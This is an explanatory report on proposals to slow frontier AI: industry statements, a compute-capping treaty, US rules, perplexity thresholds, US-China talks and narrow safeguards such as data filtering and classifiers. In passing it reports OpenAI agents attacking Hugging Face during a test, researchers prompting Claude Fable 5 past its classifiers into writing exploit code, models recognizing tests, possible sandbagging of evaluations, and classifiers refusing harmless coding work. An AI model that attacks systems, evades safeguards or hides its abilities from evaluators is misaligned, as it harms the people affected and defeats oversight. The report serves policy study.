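Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18 instead of waiting, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals. Amodei still thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable, and he wants Congress to limit the speed of every company.

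Amodei hopes that a company acting alone can start what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz thinks this works, but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. So far the race to the top has worked better for practices that slow a company down only a little. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators, but copying a training delay would set a competitor back much more.

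## What would it take for everyone to slow down together?

A company that delays its next model falls behind any competitor that doesn't. A rule that limits every competing developer removes that disadvantage, as long as companies believe the others are obeying it. Its designers have to decide who must join, what to limit, how to measure it, how to detect cheating and how to respond to it.

### What the industry has asked for

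In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, which they thought the world lacked, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, added that this would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

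The AI Futures Project replied within about a week that the government could make American companies slow down with essentially no preparation. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because the letter was about slowing all frontier AI development, including China's.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would host embedded evaluators, as some banks host government supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

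Amodei thought slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

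Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a proposed law in November. A Turkish news report, NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), gives the fullest account of it. Companies would assess the risks of models they train and use internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control dangers, and evaluators would work inside the companies. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Agencies could also halt the training or use of a model that didn't meet safety standards.

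According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and would let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version that exempts safety work. The length of the wait matters a lot. If a company finishes a new model every 45 days, a 14-day wait means its researchers must use the previous model for about a third of the time. With a 90-day wait, they are always two models behind.

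OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Their *People must remain in control of the future* also proposes that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies followed comparable standards. But they don't name anyone to enforce the standards they want. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman also took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that agreement among the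 companies will be difficult.

### A treaty that caps training

The most complete proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose stopping progress toward superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, and they think that could take decades.

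Scher and colleagues consider the United States and China the essential members of an agreement. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would form the first executive council and bring in others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, or by imposing economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues think that together the two countries could suppress any dangerous AI project outside the agreement. They favor a small council so that it can change the rules quickly.

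The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so nobody could legally train either of them again, though people could keep using models that already exist.

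Governments would then have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and information from whistleblowers. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Those 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each of 16 chips manages 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its maximum at low precision, the group manages 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate it would reach 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week and 10^24 in roughly two years. Someone with ten hidden groups could reach 10^24 in about ten weeks if the groups could train together over ordinary internet connections, which is much harder than training in one building.

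Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would give up benefits from stronger AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that no government currently has the political will. They accept the drawbacks because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, a risk Scher and colleagues consider far higher than people tolerate from any other technology. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand would have much less reason to agree.

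Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That concern would not apply to a pause under a treaty that China joined and obeyed. On thezvi, Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei also cites AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, so he may still oppose such a pause.

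### Slowing American companies first

The AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *AI 2040*, starts with a deal between the United States and China in 2029 and brings in serious domestic regulation later. The group now thinks it may be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries, the sooner the better. It suggests several kinds of rule, beginning with the easiest.

The simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies may use their compute only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle. Auditors could check this fairly easily. Companies could still generate training data before the pause, and their engineers could make existing models cheaper to run during it. A bigger drawback is that safety researchers would get no compute either. In Gan's calculations, a pause late in the takeoff period stops being useful about two months earlier if the company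 gives its freed compute to customers instead of safety. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety, but says this would complicate the rule because regulators would have to distinguish safety work from capability work.

A longer-lasting version is the split described earlier, in which companies reserve at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A company could cheat by letting an outside firm use its model to produce training data, then buying the data back. Companies would therefore have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. The government would also test how fast models improve and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. A company might deliberately make a model do badly on those tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model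 on similar tasks and reviewing the company's research.

Instead of limiting compute, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress most at the highest levels of capability. The AI Futures Project likes this because later models are more dangerous and also more useful to safety researchers. The public would also see each model before the company used it to build the next one, and the rule would delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could accept the rule because they would expect it to slow progress very little. But in Gan's model, saving the slowdown for the end is risky, because a company that learns nothing about safety in that time just runs its most dangerous models for longer.

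The group prefers a rule that caps risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the coming period, and the government would cap a weighted average of their estimates at, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence that its models were safe. It would also have a reason to choose safer but less efficient designs, or to withdraw a model that misbehaved.

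A 1 percent chance of catastrophe each month is still a lot of risk. Three companies at that level would together have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. The AI Futures Project contrasts its cap with the limit for American aircraft, a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1 percent is about 14,000 times that hourly limit. The group chose 1 percent because it thought the United States could reach it without Chinese cooperation and stay ahead of China.

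| Proposal | Who joins | What it limits | How to check | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China, then nearly all countries | Training compute, large groups of chips, some research | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence agencies | Sanctions and suppression of outside projects |
| AI Futures Project | American companies, then other countries | Compute for capability research, age of models used in research, or monthly risk | Auditors inside companies, whistleblowers | Government penalties |
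| Amodei | Companies under US law, then other democracies and, if possible, China | Use of new models to build later ones, and models that fail safety standards | Embedded evaluators, outside tests | An agency halts training or use |
| Altman and Brockman | All frontier companies | Progress beyond capability thresholds | Perplexity and other tests | Nothing proposed |

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

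Governments can set a compute limit before anyone trains a model, but compute is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

Companies first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model gives each possible token a probability. To score it, researchers take text it hasn't seen, note the probability it gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

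log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here N is the number of tokens. A lower score means better predictions. The last column below converts OpenAI's scores into the typical probability that the model assigned to the right token, assuming the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
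| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major new mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects more transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Small improvements in the perplexity score have come with large gains in ability, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki doesn't know what will appear near 0.7, but he expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. One candidate for that requirement is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no number or date.

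Pachocki admits four problems with perplexity scores. Companies train on different data and test on different text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Text is partly unpredictable, so the score can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. As models approach that floor, small improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability.

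The remaining problem is probably the most serious, because the score doesn't reflect anything companies do after the first stage of training. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stay at GPT-4's score, they could have made nearly all of the progress between those two models without breaking the agreement. Mowshowitz still thinks the measure is useful, as long as it isn't the only one.

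A limit would also make companies want a high score instead of the low one they normally want. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code. A competitor's model might predict that code badly because it had never seen anything similar, and would then appear further from the limit than it was. A fair test would need text that an independent body kept secret from every company. Other developers haven't published comparable scores, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

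### Which checks work today

Outsiders can already test finished models, and Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz doubts that these arrangements have any power to constrain companies. He thinks companies could game a mandatory risk report, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but follows a different one.

Auditors could probably soon check how a company divides its compute. They would need wide access to records and staff, but no new technology. It is harder to tell whether a model is helping with AI research or with ordinary programming, though the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do it with some practice.

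Governments can track new chips more easily than existing ones because so few companies make them. Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to data centers. This would work with existing technology, but no government has to let foreign inspectors in, and data centers contain commercial and military secrets. To reduce the number of inspections, the coalition would have to develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could detect whether someone was training a model or just running one, and these are still being researched.

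The risk cap needs the most work because nobody has an established way to estimate a company's monthly chance of losing control of its AI. The AI Futures Project relies on competent assessors and expects companies to press them for favorable estimates.

Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation immediately. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, cheating benefited the cheater only if it stayed hidden for long enough. So a check that reliably found a secret project after a few months could be better than one that was instant but easy to fool. The acceptable delay shrinks as AI progress speeds up.

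### The talks between the United States and China

China's first response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto's newsletter *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

The US and Chinese governments were nevertheless talking. On September 21, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described discussions of AI during trade negotiations as candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first meeting was due by November. *US and China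 agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the two countries would also set up a channel to warn each other of AI incidents.

By November 11, the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi also wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control.

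None of the reported commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other. Shared testing methods could eventually help with verification, and an incident channel could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the countries are a long way from the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose.

Chips may be the hardest subject. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Amodei also wants to keep the restrictions while the two countries negotiate. The restrictions preserve the American lead, which gives the United States more room to slow down, but they also make it easier for Chinese officials to believe that talk of safety is really about holding China back. The treaty would track both countries' chips, so China might find it fairer, but the United States would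 have to give up its advantage.

### Who controls the regulator?

Any institution that can stop the most powerful AI projects will have a lot of power. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan. Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out, because only they could afford the lawyers.

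A limit on compute applies equally to every frontier company, so a government would find it hard to use against a company it disliked. A risk cap would control danger best, but it also gives officials the most discretion because it depends on judgment. The AI Futures Project admits that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse a risk cap more easily.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, rather than rely on a single regulator. Scher and colleagues would leave small training runs unregulated, which answers part of Le Pogam's worry about newcomers. But any limit on training also protects whoever is ahead when it begins, because competitors can't catch up by building something better. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty could make authoritarian rule more likely in some ways. They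 think an unrestrained race would make it even more likely, because a government or company that won could use AI for surveillance and propaganda on a vast scale.

### Getting around the limit with better algorithms

A cap on training compute weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After about 15 months, a run at the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as DeepSeek-R1. After a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The hidden group of 16 chips, which needed two years to break the limit, could then train a model that good in a week.

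Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research on AI algorithms, as countries already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible. Enforcing it would still be more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper or test it on a few machines. Unlike a nuclear weapon, an algorithm also needs no rare material.

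The coalition could also lower the compute limit every year. At the assumed rate, it would have to cut the limit by two thirds annually just to keep the permitted models from becoming more capable, and over time it would have to monitor smaller groups of chips owned by many more people. Companies could instead agree to limit what models can do, measured by perplexity and other tests. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently. However, developers have to train a model to learn what it can do, so a dangerous model would already exist by the time they tested it.

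These remedies all get harder to carry out if AI takes over the search for better algorithms. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a rush of discoveries in pretraining as soon as 2027, after seeing how suddenly OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they warn that faster progress and more widely available chips would make it harder to enforce.

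## Is it better to restrict particular capabilities or to slow AI in general?

A cap on training compute makes every future model weaker, including those that would have designed drugs or taught children to read. A targeted restriction limits one hazardous capability or use, such as help with making a virus, without restricting other AI. Several options fall between these two, and the table lists options from narrowest to broadest. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

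| Restriction | What it stops | Useful work it costs | Who can enforce it | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training data | A model learning facts an attacker needs | Some medical research on the same subjects | The developer | Until somebody releases an equally strong open-weight model without the filter |
| Controls on sensitive biological data | Outsiders training specialist models on it | Work by scientists without approval | Funders, laboratories, databases | Until the data leaks or somebody repeats the experiments |
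| Refusal systems and tiered access | Most dangerous requests from unapproved users | Harmless requests that look dangerous | The developer | Until open-weight models catch up |
| Ban on using recent models for AI research | AI rapidly improving AI | Faster progress on later models | Auditors inside companies | Until competitors outside the rule catch up |
| Limits on training compute | Stronger models of every kind | Most of what those models would have done | Governments that can track chips | Until better algorithms make up for the missing compute |

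### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Language models learn about pathogens from the text they train on, so a developer can leave out text about pathogens. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the main study of this method, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by frontier standards. Some learned from ordinary data, and others from data without text about dual-use biology, the kind that helps people make both medicines and weapons. To remove that text, a simple search flagged documents containing suspicious terms, and a small AI model then selected which of them to discard.

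The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but did as well as the unfiltered models on general tests. The researchers then tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, about as much as 2,000 books. Safeguards that developers add after training failed more than ten times sooner.

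Most safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model, because whoever downloads it can remove them. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data keeps working, since the model never learned it. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, so an attacker with a good search engine could find some of the removed material and give it to the model. A much stronger model might also work out missing facts from the ordinary biology it did learn, and experiments on small models can't show whether it would.

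A developer can remove data on dangerous pathogens from a model's training set without anyone's permission and with almost no effect on ordinary users, but the model becomes less useful to scientists who study those pathogens to make vaccines. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions another technique that could avoid this problem by producing two models, one with the hazardous capability for trusted users and one without it.

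### Controlling biological data

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, and the usual safeguard for them has been to filter the training data. The developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that this safeguard's resistance to tampering had not been tested before. When researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes, some of its dual-use abilities improved. The filter may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

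An attacker who wants to put the data back can easily get genomes from public databases, and it is too late to withdraw those. But a funder could require laboratories to share new measurements, such as which mutations help a flu virus spread between mammals, only with vetted scientists. As in the pause on gain-of-function research, the government could easily check compliance where it pays for the work, but hardly at all elsewhere. Vaccine researchers without approval would have to work with less data.

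### Refusing requests and sorting users

A company can also leave a capability in the model and control who uses it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defense, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read each exchange and block anything resembling a cyberattack.

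Anthropic doesn't think anyone can make classifiers perfect. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that most people who trick the classifiers get help only with one of those requests. As a result, Fable 5 also refuses some ordinary work from honest programmers.

These controls apply only to the company's own model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro do about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Users can easily get around the safeguards on an open model, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

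In the invented timeline, holding a capability back for four to seven months would shorten the 24-month gap to between 17 and 20 months and lower the chance of a catastrophe from 21 percent to between 16 and 18 percent. At their recent rate, open-source maintainers would patch about 400 to 700 flaws in that time, a small part of their backlog.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On June 12, three days after Anthropic's release, the US government imposed its own restriction, ordering the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version of the model. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its classifiers. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude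 Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set by law.

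Anthropic then tested whether other models could get the same results as the Amazon technique. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but anyone with access to those models could check it. If it is right, the order removed very little danger. A defender of the order could reply that officials couldn't know on June 12 how much the technique made possible, and that a few weeks offline was a small loss compared with the harm a serious flaw could cause.

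On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests, which Anthropic sends to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. *Fable’s return and fallout* reports that within days some users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. The stricter classifier could partly explain this. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards.

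Defenders in the United States lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. Those abroad lost it for longer, and foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for access at the end of June. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of an AI music company, said in Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* that he realized how dependent he was on Fable 5 only when it disappeared. Businesses that had built the model into their own software also faced a legal problem, because passing a foreign colleague's request to it might count as an export.

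Chinese rivals benefited at once. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Zhipu's shares rose more than 30 percent the following Monday. Nobody can withdraw the model from people who have downloaded it.

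OpenAI didn't get the same opportunity. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, officials decided that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, had abilities similar to those that had led to Anthropic's suspension. OpenAI let the government approve each customer, and for 13 days only about 20 organizations could use the model, according to AI Central's *The Undercut*.

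Most of the spread of Chinese models happened before the suspension. On OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. Chinese models had carried more than 30 percent of the traffic every week since February 8, compared with an average of 11 percent the year before. They cost 60 to 90 percent less, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. AI Central says that American companies used them much more during the suspension, and their share did peak in June, at 46 percent. So the suspension probably sped up a shift that lower prices had started. OpenRouter's customers switch models readily, so the shift may have been smaller elsewhere.

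### Keeping recent models out of AI research

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is a middle option. Companies could sell a new model immediately, so customers would keep its benefits, but the companies would have to wait to use it for the AI research that helps build the next model.

How much a rule limiting researchers to nine-month-old models would slow AI research depends on how much AI is speeding it up. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.2 times as fast as people working alone, and a nine-month-old model makes it 1.1 times as fast. The rule then slows research by 8 percent. If the newest model makes research ten times as fast and the older one three times, the rule slows it by 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and the lasting slowdown would be smaller, because models trained nine months apart differ less once research slows.

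The AI Futures Project simulated the rule alongside its own plan for dividing compute and found the same pattern of faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research but would give up the exemptions if companies abused them. Auditors could guard against abuse of the safety research exemption by allowing it only for research that companies publish.

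The rule does little about misuse, since a criminal could use a new model on the day of its release. It would also become harder to defend as open-weight models improved. If the best of them match closed models from four to seven months earlier, as AISI found for cyber tasks, American researchers would have to use tools two to five months behind those a foreign competitor could download. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May that Chinese models trailed American ones by about eight months across several fields, which would make the researchers' tools roughly equal to the Chinese models. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem but slows research less.

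### Why compute thresholds wear out

Governments already use compute thresholds, mostly to decide which models need scrutiny rather than to forbid any. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would cross such thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

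| | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast leaves out modified versions of existing models, which regulators might also have to cover. Kumar and Manning found that the number of models covered each year would be much steadier under a relative threshold. A rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year.

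Better algorithms, which would weaken the treaty's limit, cause the opposite problem. A government that set a threshold at 10^26 FLOP would have to raise it about fourfold every year to keep covering a similar number of models. To keep covering every model of a given ability, it would instead have to cut the threshold by two thirds every year, as in the treaty example. After two years, the rising threshold would be at 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP and the falling one near 10^25, more than a hundred times lower.

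A threshold that rises over time suits people who worry that the newest models will do something nobody foresaw. A falling threshold suits a known hazard, such as detailed help with a pathogen, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous when it becomes cheap to train. But a falling threshold would soon cover many developers.

Amodei would use a compute threshold only to choose which models must undergo the outside tests he proposes. The tests would cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers, as well as automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could block a release only on those grounds. A badly placed threshold would waste testers' time on a harmless model without holding it back. A small but dangerous model could still escape testing.

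### When dangerous skills come with general ability

People who favor narrow limits think developers can separate most dangerous skills from useful ones. If a company can stop its model from helping people make smallpox but keep its help with cancer research, the world gets safer from smallpox and patients don't have to wait for cancer drugs. Supporters of narrow limits argue that a compute cap gives up nearly all of AI's benefits to prevent a few harmful uses, and that better algorithms will make the cap ineffective anyway.

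People who favor general limits think dangerous skills arrive as part of general ability. A narrow limit would only hide the skill, and anyone who got around the limit could use it in full. Narrow limits also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI couldn't predict which abilities its models would gain as their perplexity scores improved, so nobody could have written a targeted rule for those abilities.

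The two camps may also be worried about different dangers, so they could agree that safeguards against biological misuse work and still disagree about whether they are enough. Suppose biological misuse accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the timeline's 1 percent monthly hazard. Safeguards that removed nine tenths of that part would lower the chance of a catastrophe during the 24-month gap from 21 percent to 14. If biological misuse accounted for only 0.1 points and most of the rest came from loss of control, the same safeguards would lower the chance only to about 20 percent.

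Biology is the field where dangerous skills are easiest to separate from useful ones. Much of the hazard comes from specialized knowledge, and filtering it out of the training data keeps it out of a model even after the developer publishes the weights. Compute thresholds work poorly here because specialist biological models need far less compute than frontier chatbots. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would miss Evo 2. Filtering would fail if even one strong open-weight developer refused. But it takes away almost none of a model's general ability, so asking Chinese companies to filter is a much smaller request than asking them to stop training. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if models as strong as Mythos are dangerous, China won't want them to be open either.

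In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use nearly the same skill. Anthropic described the technique behind the suspension as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. Access controls work better than filtering training data because they distinguish between users instead of between skills, but a lead of four to seven months is too short for maintainers to clear the backlog at their present speed. Either more people have to write and install patches, or something has to delay the open models too. A slowdown at the frontier would delay open models only to the extent that their developers learn from American models.

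Restricting particular capabilities works least well against loss of control. Developers have no obvious set of dangerous documents to remove from the training data, and often there is no outside user to refuse. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that OpenAI was running. The skills they needed, such as writing code and working for hours without supervision, are the ones customers pay for. Access controls can reduce the damage, but if a company doesn't know how to keep its next model under control, the surest safeguard is to limit how quickly it builds that model. The nine-month rule limits that pace where AI speeds up its own development, and a compute cap limits it more broadly. Amodei thinks that for now regulators should treat AI like aircraft and test each model before release. He also thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear materials,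 perhaps soon, and that governments might then need more aggressive limits.

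## Which approach is politically easier?

Any limit on AI, narrow or broad, will face opposition from the people who would lose money. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why such opponents often have the advantage. Suppose a law to slow AI would cost three companies $10 billion each and be worth $200 to each of 260 million American adults. The country would gain, since the benefits total $52 billion and the costs $30 billion. But each company could sensibly spend up to $100 million to raise its chance of blocking the law by one percentage point, while a one-point change in the law's chances is worth only $2 to each adult. Three companies can also organize far more easily than 260 million people.

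The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He thought policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits pass mainly when a scandal or a skilled advocate gets the public's attention. Slowing AI would be a policy of this kind. Policies that many people pay for and a few benefit from tend to pass quietly. Safety funding is closer to this second kind, because each taxpayer pays very little, or a donor volunteers the money, and the researchers who receive it have good reason to ask for more.

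### How much money goes to safety

There is no agreed total for spending on AI safety, partly because companies mix it with other research. The sums announced by governments and donors are small. In February 2025 the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months. That July the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project with £15 million, or about $20 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (about $83 million an hour), mostly on data centers and chips.

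| Purpose | Amount | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025 | about $20 million | 15 minutes |
| Open Philanthropy's offer for safety research, 2025 | about $40 million | half an hour |
| IFP's proposed yearly budget for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | at least $84 million | one hour |
| OpenAI's subsidies for access to Daybreak, 2026 | $1 billion | 12 hours |

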